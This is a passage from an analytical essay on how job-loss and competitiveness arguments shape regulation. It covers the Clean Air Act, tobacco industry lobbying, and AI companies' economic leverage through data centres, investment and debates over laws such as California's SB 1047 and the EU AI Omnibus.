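A county official has good reason to care about the relative figure, because a job that moves to the next state is lost to the county that regulated, though not to the country. A firm's threat to move is therefore more credible against a local rule than a national one. Before 1970, when states were mainly responsible for regulating air pollution, few of them found it in their interest to be strict.

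Neither figure shows what happened to the workers. Walker (2013), in *The Transitional Costs of Sectoral Reallocation*, followed them from job to job after Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. Workers in newly regulated plants together lost more than $5.4 billion in earnings. The average loss was equivalent to 20% of a worker's earnings before the change, according to a summary by the labour-economics institute IZA, *Award-winning paper on the costs of environmental policy* (2016).

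A minority of the workforce bore nearly all of the cost behind that average. People who stayed with their employer lost almost nothing, while those who left within four years lost more than 130% of a year's pay over the following years, according to an earlier version of the paper (Walker (2012), *The Transitional Costs of Sectoral Reallocation*). That version put the total cost higher than the later one did, at $9 billion, so its figure for leavers may also be somewhat too high. But some of these people probably left by choice, which would bias the figure downward.

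The EPA estimated the health benefits of the 1990 amendments at between $160 billion and $1.6 trillion over twenty years. Even the lower figure is about thirty times the lost earnings. A rule's benefits can far exceed the earnings workers lose and the rule can still fail the official's inequality, because dismissed workers know whom to blame but people who avoid lung disease don't know that the EPA protected them.

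Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih looked instead at employment across whole industries, namely paper, plastics, petroleum and steel. They divided the effect of environmental spending into three parts. First, higher costs raise prices, so the industry sells less and needs fewer workers. Second, producing each ton cleanly takes more labour and materials. Third, the cleaner method may rely more on workers or more on machines. According to a summary of their paper, *Jobs vs. The Environment* (2000), an extra $1 million of environmental spending was associated with an average net gain of 1.5 jobs, which was within the margin of error. In plastics the gain was 6.9 jobs.

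Those averages are too uncertain to rely on. Researchers applied the same model to more industries and years in *Environmental Regulation And Industry Employment* and got widely varying results, including job gains too large to believe. They could not find a satisfactory explanation, and they questioned the frequent use of the original averages. But an article in Resources about more recent economic modelling also concludes that environmental policy has little net effect on total employment, especially in the long run, though it can move many jobs from some industries to others. The article's co-author warns against relying heavily on any job estimate, including those from the article's own model.

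A rule can therefore have little net effect on employment and still badly hurt some workers. Suppose a rule eliminates 1,000 jobs at a smelter and creates 1,000 elsewhere, at firms that make filters and at cleaner competitors. The new jobs may be in another state and require other skills, and the people who get them may never know that the rule created them. The smelter workers, however, know what they lost, and they live near one another, belong to the same union and vote in the same district.

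According to the Resources article, employers often shrink by hiring less instead of dismissing people, and phasing in a rule gives them more time to do so. A gradual rule should therefore leave opponents fewer identifiable victims to point to. Even so, workers may blame regulation for job losses it did not cause. Manufacturing employment in the rich countries of the OECD fell as energy prices rose between 2000 and 2014. This correlation doesn't show that higher energy prices caused the job losses, but it helps explain why people see environmental rules as a threat to jobs.

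### Decisions made in hard times

The jobs argument seems to have succeeded in September 2011. The EPA was about to tighten the national limit on ozone, the main ingredient of smog, from 75 parts per billion to 70. Business groups had warned the White House all summer about job losses. On 2 September the government reported that the economy had added no jobs in August and that unemployment was 9.1%. The same day, President Obama told the EPA to withdraw the standard. He said he wanted to reduce regulatory burdens and uncertainty while the economy recovered, and that the EPA was due to review the limit in 2013 anyway.

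The EPA adopted the limit of 70 in October 2015, when unemployment was about 5%. This fits the inequality closely, since Obama had rejected the rule in 2011, when jobs were scarce. But he was also facing re-election then, and wasn't in 2015. The economic case for the rule was also close. The EPA had estimated its annual costs at $19 billion to $25 billion and its benefits at $13 billion to $37 billion.

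Another decision suggests that high unemployment alone was not enough to stop a rule. In December 2011, with unemployment at 8.5%, the Obama administration limited mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants. Unions representing miners, boilermakers and electrical workers had warned that the rule would destroy jobs. But the rule's estimated benefits were several times its costs, and the EPA had agreed to a court-enforced deadline. The ozone decision, by contrast, was voluntary, so Obama could postpone it without openly rejecting cleaner air.

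The Clean Air Act of 1970 passed despite a recession that lasted from December 1969 to November 1970. Unemployment rose from 3.5% to 6.1% in the twelve months before President Nixon signed it. Car makers warned of dire consequences, and Ford's Lee Iacocca said the bill could halt car production after the start of 1975. The Senate still passed its version by 73 votes to 0, and only one House member voted against the House version. Millions of people had joined the first Earth Day that April, and Nixon was competing with Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely opponent in 1972, to look tougher on pollution. In terms of the inequality, B was very large. Because the law was national, firms also had little to gain by threatening to move to a more lenient state, at least if they made products such as cars that had to meet the same limits everywhere.

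California's Proposition 23 was the most direct test of the jobs argument, because it tied the state's climate law to the unemployment rate. The measure would have suspended the 2006 law until unemployment stayed at or below 5.5% for a full year. State unemployment was above 12% when Californians voted in November 2010, higher than the national rate at the time of the ozone decision. Voters rejected the measure by about 62% to 38%.

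Unemployment alone can't explain these outcomes. One difference was that clean-energy companies and their investors defended California's climate law, arguing that suspending it would destroy jobs, so voters heard a jobs argument from each side. The Republican governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, also opposed the measure, and its opponents raised about three times as much money as its supporters. Opponents could point out that two Texas oil refiners, Valero and Tesoro, were among the measure's main funders, which presumably made its supporters' concern for Californian workers less convincing. The ozone standard had no comparable industry support, and its most prominent defenders were health and environmental groups.

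Voters may also have been reluctant to undo an existing law. The same voters approved Proposition 26, which made it harder for the state to charge polluters fees, so the result was not a general endorsement of environmental rules.

In 1970 the United Auto Workers lobbied alongside environmental groups for strict limits on car exhausts. That weakened the car makers' warnings, because the people whose jobs were supposedly in danger were asking for the law. By 1977, after a severe recession and heavy layoffs in the industry, the union had joined the companies in asking for weaker limits, and Congress postponed them. Because the union and the law were the same in both years, this is some of the best evidence that job insecurity makes threats of job losses more effective. It's not conclusive, because the oil crisis and competition from imports had also changed the industry. In California, unions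 were divided over Proposition 23, so its backers could not claim to speak for workers as a whole.

Kazis and Grossman urged environmentalists to win unions over by including compensation and new jobs for displaced workers in their proposals. In the inequality, this would lower w, the political weight of each lost job. Congress tried this in 1990, but it set aside $50 million for retraining and other help, less than 1% of the earnings that Walker found workers had lost.

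## How the tobacco industry counted jobs and recruited allies

U.S. Steel could frighten officials in Gary because so many of their voters worked at its mill. Cigarette companies had that advantage in only a few places. Six south-eastern states had 91% of US tobacco farming and manufacturing jobs, according to GAO's *Tobacco* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors, so a senator from Kansas had little reason to worry about a cigarette factory closing. The Tobacco Institute, the manufacturers' trade association, tried to make such senators worry by attributing jobs in every state to tobacco, an attempt to raise J in the official's inequality without employing anyone.

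### From a study to a leaflet

The industry began by paying well-known firms for economic studies. Chase Econometrics published one in 1985 with figures for 1983, and Price Waterhouse published another in 1992 with figures for 1990. For such studies, economists first counted the people who grow tobacco, make cigarettes or sell them, then added workers at suppliers, such as makers of paper and fertiliser, and finally the jobs that all these people support by spending their wages on housing, cars and food.

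The last group was usually the largest. In September 1985 the institute's chairman, Horace Kornegay, asked a Senate subcommittee to let a temporary increase in the cigarette tax expire. The Senate Finance Committee's *Expiring Cigarette Excise Tax Provisions* (1986) records him saying that producing and distributing tobacco products had involved 710,000 jobs in 1983, and that another 1.6 million had depended on those workers' spending.

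Price Waterhouse's totals were similar. It attributed 681,351 jobs to the industry and its suppliers, and assumed that each of them created another 2.35 elsewhere, for a total of about 2.3 million. According to the Surgeon General's *Economic Approaches*, the accountants Arthur Andersen, working for an anti-smoking coalition, found that only 259,616 of the 681,351 jobs were in growing, manufacturing, warehousing or wholesaling. The rest were in shops and at suppliers, and most of those people, such as shop assistants who also sold other goods, did not work full-time on tobacco. Others then used Price Waterhouse's figures to forecast job losses. The economist Dwight Lee predicted that a 75-cent tax increase proposed in 1993 would eliminate 82,000 jobs in the tobacco sector and 192,000 elsewhere, almost exactly Price Waterhouse's ratio.

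Next, the institute divided the totals by state. In a Kansas leaflet dated August 1988, it used the Chase study to credit tobacco with 19,044 jobs in the state, where farmers were harvesting 28 acres of tobacco at the time. It attributed 14,115 of those jobs to workers' spending. The leaflet is in the same file as *Talking Points Tobacco Institute*, notes for a speech by Bob Dole, the Kansas senator who led the Senate Republicans.

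Finally, the institute planned to have outside groups argue against cigarette taxes. According to its July 1984 plan, quoted in SourceWatch's *C4C (Doc Index)*, the most effective protests would come from groups with little else in common with the industry. At the 1985 hearing, W.L. Carter, a North Carolina farmer who led the state's tobacco growers' association, spoke right after Kornegay. He blamed the tax for falling sales and warned that it was a bad time for farmers to look for other work. The tobacco workers' union and the tobacco retailers' association sent written statements.

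### Gross and net job loss

The industry's critics could accept its job totals, but they disagreed with it about what would happen to those jobs if people smoked less. Among four estimates that GAO compared, one by the health economist Kenneth Warner, a leading critic, came to 1.79 million jobs, and the Tobacco Institute's came to 1.81 million.

The Kansas leaflet leaves out that people who stop buying cigarettes spend the money on other things, which also supports jobs. Liang, Chaloupka and Ierulli point out in *Measuring the Impact of Tobacco on State Economies* that Chase's own economists admitted this and expected almost no difference in national economic activity with or without tobacco.

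Suppose that smokers spend $100 million a year less on cigarettes and spend it on other things instead. Suppose also that each $1 million spent on tobacco supports eight jobs, mostly in the tobacco-growing region, and that each $1 million spent on other goods supports nine, mostly elsewhere:

| | Tobacco region | Rest of the country | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost (gross loss) | 600 | 200 | 800 |
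| Jobs gained | 150 | 750 | 900 |
| Net change | −450 | +550 | +100 |

An industry study would report the 800. If it also counted 2.35 extra jobs for each of them, it would report 2,680. But the 900 new jobs also support further spending, so counting them the same way gives 3,015, and the country still gains more jobs than it loses.

Nicolas, Warner and colleagues (1996), in *Employment Implications of Declining Tobacco Product Sales for the Regional Economies*, did this calculation with a computer model of nine US regions. They removed some or all spending on tobacco from 1993 onwards, redistributed it according to consumers' normal habits, and compared the result with a forecast in which nothing changed. By 2000 the effects were:

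| | Six tobacco states | Rest of the country | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US spending on tobacco stops | −222,000 | +355,000 | +133,000 |
| Tobacco use falls twice as fast as before | −36,600 | +56,300 | +19,700 |

Every region outside the six states gained jobs in both cases. In the second case, which is more realistic, the tobacco states lost only 0.2% of employment. The country gained jobs overall because most of the goods and services people would buy instead take more labour to produce than cigarettes do.

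The model has weaknesses. GAO notes that it assumes people spend all the money on American products and that enough unemployed workers are available to fill the new jobs. The second assumption is most likely to hold in a recession, when the jobs argument is also most persuasive, but the first is then weaker because people may save some of the money. The new jobs may also pay less. The Department of Agriculture estimated a net gain of 156,000 jobs if smokers switched to snacks and drinks, but it expected lower average wages.

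A tax is slightly different because people who keep smoking pay more. Economists at the USDA Economic Research Service estimated that a $1 rise in the price of a pack would eliminate 75,000 to 97,000 jobs, before counting any jobs gained. Consumers would spend more on cigarettes overall, and the extra money would go to the government, so any offsetting jobs would depend on the government spending it or cutting other taxes.

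Experience in the tobacco counties also suggests that the industry exaggerated. Tobacco production fell sharply during the 1980s, but total personal income in those counties grew by an average of 28% after inflation between 1979 and 1989, according to the Surgeon General. Tobacco provided less than 1% of that income. The average shows little about how the growers themselves fared, and some of them lost their farms.

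People could make the same mistake in the opposite direction with AI. If they count the jobs AI eliminates but ignore what customers or shareholders do with the money saved, they are also reporting a gross loss rather than a net one.

### Unions with reasons of their own

In 1984 the Tobacco Institute and the tobacco workers' union set up a joint labour-management committee, which the institute paid for. Balbach, Barbeau and colleagues (2005), who studied the industry's internal documents for *Political coalitions for mutual advantage*, report that the institute used the committee's unions to resist rules against smoking at work. They conclude that the committee succeeded partly because it served its members' own interests.

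Few union members outside the tobacco industry would lose their jobs if people smoked less, so the committee gave their unions other reasons to oppose cigarette taxes and smoking bans. In New York, it argued that the taxes were unfair to people on low incomes and that workplace bans interfered with collective bargaining, according to *Labor and the Tobacco Institute's Labor Management Committee in New York State* (Levenstein, Delaurier and colleagues, 2005). Both were real concerns for unions. Smokers on low incomes pay a larger share of their income in cigarette tax than richer smokers do, and a union that lets an employer change one working condition without negotiation may find it harder to object to the next change.

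Union leaders warmed to the Tobacco Institute within three years, according to an internal memo quoted in the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Buying Innocence by Association*. When the institute first attended the winter meetings of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, most union leaders and their staff were "openly hostile". Three years later, in February 1987, the reception "could not have been friendlier". The memo is the institute's own account of its success, so it may be too flattering.

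Levenstein and colleagues report that most of New York's unions had changed sides by the late 1990s. Evidence that secondhand smoke causes cancer had probably made it harder for unions to defend smoking at work, since their own members were breathing the smoke. When the European Union considered a smoke-free policy, commercial opposition was divided, partly because some firms feared being associated with tobacco, according to *Unpacking commercial sector opposition to European smoke-free policy*.

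### Forecasts for restaurants and bars

The industry and its allies also predicted that smoke-free laws would ruin restaurants. Beverly Hills, California, banned smoking in restaurants in 1987. The newly formed Beverly Hills Restaurant Association said business had fallen by 30%, and the city relaxed the law within months. Sales-tax records showed no such fall. The association's president, Barry Fogel, later admitted that the tobacco industry had organised the group and helped pay its legal bills.

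In 2003 Michelle Scollo and colleagues reviewed 97 studies of smoke-free laws in the journal *Tobacco Control*. The best-designed ones, which used objective data such as tax receipts or employment records, all found that the laws had either no effect or a positive effect on sales and jobs. Studies that reported losses relied mostly on predictions or owners' impressions, and the tobacco industry or its allies had funded most of them.

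Owners may have been sincere. They could easily imagine losing the smokers they served every night, but had never met the customers who stayed away because of the smoke. A law that covers every restaurant in town also gives smokers little reason to switch restaurants. Scott Adams and Chad Cotti compared US counties in 2007 and found that bars lost employment after a smoking ban, while restaurants in general did not. The industry's forecasts were badly wrong about restaurants, but bar owners had some reason to want an exemption.

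### What the argument won

In 1985, Kornegay wanted the federal tax cut from 16 cents a pack to 8, and the subcommittee's chairman, John Chafee, wanted it raised to 32. Congress left it at 16. The jobs argument may have helped prevent the increase, but it wasn't enough to win the cut when the government was running large deficits and 75% of the public, in a Gallup poll that June, opposed lowering the tax.

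The industry faced lower taxes and weaker smoking laws where it employed more people. In February 2006 the six leading tobacco-growing states taxed cigarettes at an average of 25.7 cents a pack, compared with 100.5 cents in states that grew none. On a 1999 index of laws against indoor smoking, the non-growing states scored almost five times as high. Liang and colleagues cite two studies that also link tobacco production to weaker rules, but call the evidence limited. Growing states may differ in other ways that affect policy, such as how many of their voters smoke.

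Shopkeepers could be just as effective at opposing regulation in towns that grew no tobacco. *Tobacco industry and public health responses to state and local efforts* (McDaniel and Malone, 2020) identifies 22 proposals since 1969 to end tobacco sales in a US state, county or town, nearly all of which failed. Westminster, Massachusetts, had only eight tobacco retailers when its health board proposed a ban in 2014. Hundreds of residents came to the hearing, which became so unruly that the board stopped it after 23 minutes and left with a police escort. The board later dropped the plan. Such bans faced other obstacles besides jobs. Many residents objected to losing a personal freedom, and health groups usually opposed the bans for lack of evidence. In 2019, however, several health groups supported a ban in Beverly Hills, which became the first American city this century to pass one.

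The industry has continued to use the method. After Minnesota raised its tobacco tax in 2013, a research firm paid by tobacco companies and their allies reported that the increase had caused job losses, but state employment data did not support this, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. Despite these efforts, U.S. sales of taxed cigarette packs fell from 23.0 billion in 1997 to 9.1 billion in 2023, according to the Campaign's *The Shrinking Role of Tobacco Farming and Tobacco Product Manufacturing* (2026).

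### Lower-income countries

As smoking declined in rich countries, the companies took the argument to poorer ones. In *A Systematic Review of Tobacco Industry Tactics in Southeast Asia*, Amul, Tan and van der Eijk (2020) analysed 134 articles and found that industry groups often presented tobacco as a source of economic growth and jobs, especially for farmers. The groups' alliances with growers, local governments and ministries weakened or delayed marketing rules. In the Philippines the industry held off graphic health warnings for three decades. In Indonesia its lobbyists kept the country out of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty.

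These results can't be credited to the jobs argument alone, because companies also sued governments and in some cases bribed officials. Laos agreed not to raise tobacco taxes from 2001 to 2026 as part of a joint venture with Imperial Tobacco. Still, the jobs argument is probably stronger in a country where many people farm and few can claim unemployment benefit. It may even be correct in a few places. Malawi exports nearly all its tobacco, so if the rest of the world stopped smoking, Malawi would lose the jobs while the money once spent on tobacco went elsewhere. But a law against smoking within Malawi would do its growers little harm.

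Amul and colleagues suggest that governments may respond better to the economic benefits of tobacco control than to its health benefits. Making that economic case would give officials a jobs argument on each side, as Californians had when they voted on Proposition 23.

### Paying the growers, and what else changed

American growers were the industry's most sympathetic allies, but their interests differed from the companies'. By 2002, imported leaf made up 46% of the tobacco in US cigarettes. Tobacco manufacturers had also cut their workforce from almost 61,000 in 1977 to about 28,000 in 2000, partly by automating and moving production abroad.

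Growers also had quotas, which a government could buy. Under a farm programme dating from the 1930s, each grower needed a quota to sell tobacco, and quota owners could rent theirs out. Every fall in smoking threatened the quotas' value. In 1994 the Coalition on Smoking OR Health, which had hired Arthur Andersen, proposed buying the quotas with part of the revenue from a higher cigarette tax. Health organisations and growers' groups agreed on common principles in 1998.

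Congress ended the tobacco quotas in 2004 and promised quota owners and growers about $10 billion over ten years, collected from manufacturers and importers. The Senate had tied the payments to a law letting the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate tobacco, but the House refused, and the payments went ahead without it. The buyout may still have made later rules easier to pass, since growers no longer had quotas to defend.

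Several of those rules came during the worst recession since the 1930s. In February 2009, with unemployment above 8%, Congress raised the federal cigarette tax by 62 cents to pay for children's health insurance. In June, with unemployment at 9.5%, it gave the FDA authority over tobacco. North Carolina, the largest tobacco-growing state, banned smoking in restaurants and bars from January 2010, although about a tenth of its workforce was unemployed.

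The buyout can't explain all this. Tobacco's share of North Carolina's economy had fallen by nearly 60% between 1979 and 1999, so the state had less to lose. Lawsuits had made the companies' internal documents public, and the 1998 settlement with the states had closed the Tobacco Institute. The industry was also divided over the FDA law, which Philip Morris, the largest manufacturer, supported. The health case for regulation had also been overwhelming for a long time. Congress gave the FDA its authority 45 years after the Surgeon General first reported that smoking causes lung cancer.

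## What AI companies can offer or withhold from governments

Tobacco companies had to stretch their job totals because few states had a cigarette factory, and AI developers have even fewer workers. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 5,000 in June, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*. Together they employed about a third as many people as US tobacco manufacturers did in 2000. The numbers abroad are much smaller. OpenAI's British arm averaged 110 staff in 2025, according to Ingham's *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (2026).

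A company with 4,500 employees is about the size of the factory in the earlier example, so J, the number of jobs at stake, isn't negligible if most of those jobs are in one city. But w, the political weight of each lost job, is low because a researcher who leaves OpenAI can probably find work at a rival nearby, which few steelworkers in Gary could have done. Google, Microsoft and Amazon employ far more people, but a rule on testing powerful models would not affect most of their work.

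### Jobs at data centres

AI companies and their partners can offer more jobs by building data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. Virginia has more data centres than anywhere else in the world. According to JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a review by the state legislature's auditors, a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. Construction takes 12 to 18 months and employs about 1,500 workers at its peak. JLARC attributed 74,000 Virginia jobs to the industry, including jobs at suppliers, and 59,000 of them came from construction.

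U.S. Steel could threaten to close a mill where people already worked. A data-centre company gains little leverage by threatening to close a finished building with 50 employees, but it can threaten not to start the next one. Virginia keeps its construction jobs only while companies keep starting new buildings.

The industry's national job totals resemble the Tobacco Institute's. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta formed, expects US data centres to create 4.7 million temporary construction jobs and about 697,000 permanent ones, CBS News reports. At 50 workers per building, that many permanent jobs would require about 14,000 typical data centres. The country has just over 4,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *States Begin to Rethink Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026). The gap is wide, even though some campuses are much larger than the typical building and companies will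 build more of them.

Hicks explains in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* that the standard method for such forecasts estimates gross effects. It counts every data centre job as new to the region, although some of the people who take these jobs leave other local employers.

In Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, Dany Bahar and Greg Wright estimated the net effect on jobs by comparing places where a data centre opened with places where a company announced one and then cancelled it. Companies choose places that are already growing, so a comparison with ordinary counties would count growth that was coming anyway as an effect of the data centre. After a first large data centre opened, employment in data processing rose by 56% over ten years, but from such a small base that the typical county gained only about 100 to 200 jobs. Wages did not change. The data end in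 2024, so they mostly predate the largest AI campuses.

*Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) reports more positive results. It uses the fact that companies laid fibre-optic cable along old transport routes, which makes some counties convenient for data centres for reasons unrelated to their recent growth. It found lasting gains in total employment and, unlike Brookings, higher wages. House prices also rose, and electricity prices rose later. The gains may depend on location, since *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (Yue and Zeng, 2026) found hardly any effect in rural economies. A governor can truthfully say that data centres bring jobs, but they probably won't replace the jobs a rural county lost when a factory closed.

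### Companies that predict job losses

When a steelmaker warned of layoffs, it blamed regulation. AI executives have said that their own products will cause layoffs, and Dario Amodei's forecast of 10–20% unemployment is the best-known example. If one of their companies argues that a law would slow AI and eliminate jobs, a legislator can reply that slowing AI might save more jobs than the law would eliminate.

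The companies do have a consistent answer. If AI will replace an accountant in Ohio whether it is trained in California or in China, a strict American law would save no accountants' jobs and would also drive engineers, construction work and tax revenue abroad. On this view, jobs depend on who leads the industry, so the argument about jobs becomes one about competitiveness. Vice President JD Vance made a hopeful version of this argument in Paris in February 2025, when he attacked heavy regulation of AI and promised that the technology would create American jobs.

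The AI companies' argument is harder to use on a frightened voter than a steelmaker's was. A welder in Gary knew which job the steelmaker was threatening, whereas an accountant in Ohio has to accept that she will lose her job either way and should want the replacement to be American.

### Growth, share prices and taxes

Governments depend on AI companies more for investment than for employment. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up about 4% of US output in the first half of 2025 but 92% of the growth in output. Not all of that investment was for AI, and much of the equipment was imported, and spending on imports does not add to GDP. Furman added that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown faster. The 92% is a gross figure, like the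 tobacco industry's job counts, because it does not subtract the growth those other industries might have had.

Spending on data-centre construction ran at an annual rate of $59.3 billion in May 2026, 23% more than a year earlier, according to the contractors' association AGC. That was 8% of private non-residential construction but only about 0.2% of GDP, because the figure excludes the equipment inside, which costs more than the building.

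Share prices also make governments dependent on AI companies. Investors valued OpenAI at $840 billion in its latest funding round, Reuters reported in March. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich and colleagues estimated in 2021 that American households spend about 3 cents less a year for every dollar of stock wealth they lose. At that rate, a $5 trillion fall in AI-related shares would reduce annual spending by roughly $150 billion, or 0.5% of GDP. A testing requirement would be very unlikely to cause such a crash, but officials could still worry that it might.

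Data centres appeal to local officials because they bring in tax revenue. In Virginia's more established data-centre markets, the industry provides from less than 1% to 31% of local government revenue, according to News-Press NOW. States, however, have given up a lot of revenue to attract data centres, mainly by exempting their equipment from sales tax. Equipment for a $5 billion data centre could easily cost more than $1 billion a year, according to the Tax Foundation, a research group cited by Fortune (2026). At a 6% sales tax rate, the state would forgo $60 million a year, or $300,000 per job if the data centre employed 200 people.

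The exemptions have cost far more than states expected:

| State | Early figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | about $100 million a year | $1.6 billion (fiscal 2025) |
| Texas | $130 million | more than $1 billion (fiscal 2025) |
| Georgia | $10 million (2020) | $2.5 billion (projected, fiscal 2026) |
| Illinois | $10 million | $370 million (over the programme's first four years) |

Most of these figures come from Bloomberg Government, and Georgia's projection comes from AutoInformed. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, objects to calling this a subsidy, since states usually exempt business equipment from sales tax.

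The companies may have needed the exemptions less than the states thought, which would make the exemptions weaker evidence of structural power than they seem. Brookings found that state incentives equalled only about 2% of construction investment in counties with hyperscale centres, the huge ones that companies such as Amazon and Google build for their own use. Those companies chose sites mainly for power, land and fibre. States have also begun to take some of the money back. Virginia ended its regular 2026 session without a budget because legislators could not agree on the exemption, and the state then introduced a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres' electricity, according to George Mason University (2026). A centre that draws 100 megawatts around the clock would pay nearly $10 million a year.

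Data centres also give AI companies an ally with a real membership, the construction unions, which have welcomed the work. Google has helped to pay for training electricians. But as long as the building goes ahead, an electrician has no obvious reason to care whether an AI company must test its models. The AFL-CIO, to which most construction unions belong, opposed a federal ban on state AI laws in 2025 because states were trying to protect workers. To turn the unions against safety rules, the companies would have to persuade them that the rules would stop construction. The tobacco industry had to give its allies other reasons to help when their jobs were not at risk.

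The officials who depend on data centres are also not the ones who write AI safety regulation. A county in Virginia may get a third of its budget from data centres, but its supervisors have no say over model testing. California has authority over developers based there, and they remain subject to its law even if they train their models in Virginia or Texas. Moving a data centre therefore doesn't avoid the regulation, whereas moving a factory to a lenient county did under the Clean Air Act.

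### If the economy weakens

A weak economy would probably make national governments more dependent on AI investment at first. Other companies cut spending in a recession, so whatever AI companies kept spending would be a larger share of the total. Construction workers would have fewer other projects to go to, so the 319,000 construction jobs above trend that Goldman Sachs has linked to data centres would be harder to replace.

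But AI companies have already promised much of the money. An investor quoted in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) says Anthropic alone has $637 billion of computing commitments in contracts it can't cancel. Many of these contracts require minimum payments even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity. A company can't credibly threaten to withhold money it must pay. Some deals are easier to exit. For example, either side can end Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, for up to $120.5 billion through 2029, with 90 days' notice.

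These commitments create a different danger for officials. Anthropic's customers mostly pay by usage and can leave, while its own spending commitments last for years. If a recession cut its revenue, the company could tell a government, perhaps truthfully, that it cannot afford a costly rule. Officials who had seen AI investment support the economy would then have reason to fear a developer's failure, much as they feared bank failures in 2008. However, if falling AI investment had caused the recession, the companies would have little new investment to offer.

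State governments might reduce tax breaks for data centres when revenue falls, because they have to balance their budgets and an exemption worth $1.6 billion is an obvious target. Bloomberg Government notes that data centres' small permanent workforce already makes their tax breaks a target for politicians who want to fund other tax cuts.

AI companies also need governments' permission to build data centres. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed stopping construction of large AI data centres until Congress passed laws on AI safety, worker protection and the environment. Congress hasn't adopted the bill, but it shows how a government could use its own leverage, by withholding permission to build until AI is regulated. More than 100 local communities had imposed moratoriums by the time the bill was proposed, according to Brookings, though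 mostly over electricity, water and land.

### The claim that rules would help China

The economic warning officials in Washington repeat most often is that regulation would let China take the lead in AI. Unlike a factory's threat to move, which was strongest against local rules, this argument works best against national ones and doesn't require any company to threaten to leave. It is also hard to refute, because nobody can observe how the race would have gone without the rule.

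The argument's strength depends on what a rule does. Suppose American developers are six months ahead. If a law requires them to test each model for a month before release, and they continue their research in the meantime, their lead in released products falls to five months and stays there. If a law instead slows their research by 10%, they lose about 1.2 months of their lead every year and have none left after five years. The argument is therefore fairly weak against testing and incident reporting, and much stronger against a slowdown that applies to only one country.

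China's actions also matter. China has regulated public chatbots since 2023 and makes their developers pass a security assessment, though largely to control political content. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) expects little global cooperation before a major incident.

### The veto of SB 1047

Three decisions show how officials have weighed these arguments. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to follow a safety plan, report safety incidents, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. It would also have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm.

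OpenAI used a version of the traditional threat to leave when it wrote to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Bloomberg reported that the company had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices because of uncertainty over regulation. Wiener replied that the bill covered any developer doing business in the state, wherever its headquarters were. The threat was much less credible than a steelmaker's because a company would have had to give up its Californian customers as well as its offices to escape the law.

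Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He began his explanation by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He objected mainly that the bill covered models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them, and he warned that it could hold back innovation. He did not predict job losses, and at least in public, competitiveness clearly mattered to him much more than employment. He may also have had an unstated worry about tax revenue, because California relies heavily on income tax from high earners, many of whom own technology shares.

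Exactly a year later Newsom signed California's current law on frontier AI, also written by Wiener. State unemployment was between 5% and 6% both times, so the job market can't explain why he changed his mind. The new law kept SB 1047's requirements for published safety plans and incident reports but dropped the compulsory audits and the shutdown requirement. Anthropic endorsed the new law, whereas it had said only that the benefits of SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs. The companies' objections seem to have made the law less demanding, but they didn't prevent it from passing.

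### The EU's AI Omnibus

The European Union's AI Omnibus delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which cover AI in areas such as hiring, lending and education. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties would have begun. The European Commission originally proposed giving companies that use AI in these areas until December 2027 at the latest, and makers of products that contain AI, such as medical devices, until August 2028.

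The Commission's main arguments were competitiveness and cost. It said its wider package of digital reforms could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause so that Europe would not fall behind. Most of these companies use AI rather than develop it. Airbus employs more than 150,000 people, so a rule that burdens users of AI can draw opposition from employers with far more leverage than OpenAI or Anthropic.

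Even so, jobs were a minor part of the case, and EU unemployment was close to its record low of about 6%. A jobs argument would also have been awkward because the delayed duties are partly there to protect workers, for example from unfair hiring software.

People may overstate how much the competitiveness argument influenced this decision. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, so even someone who fully supported the AI Act could have wanted a delay. The Omnibus also kept the main duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, the part of the Act closest to AI safety regulation.

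### Federal attempts to limit state laws

Supporters of the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws argued in 2025 that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in their race with China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That margin overstates how many senators rejected the argument, because a compromise had collapsed just before the vote and even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it. Still, the China argument had not kept the Republican majority united. Seventeen Republican governors had opposed the measure, and other critics wanted to keep state laws that protected children, consumers and musicians. Supporters tried again that December through the annual defence bill and failed.

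President Trump could act on the argument without a vote. In his executive order that month, he wrote that the United States was in a race with its adversaries and that its AI companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation. The order also threatened states financially, telling officials to look for ways to deny some broadband money to those with laws the administration considered too strict.

In all three cases, officials and companies relied more on the competitiveness argument than on the jobs argument. But none of the decisions came during a recession, and the jobs argument might have been more prominent if unemployment had been at 9%. The competitiveness argument was enough for a president and contributed to a governor's veto, but it could not win a majority in Congress, and state legislatures continued to pass AI laws.

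### Companies that asked for limits

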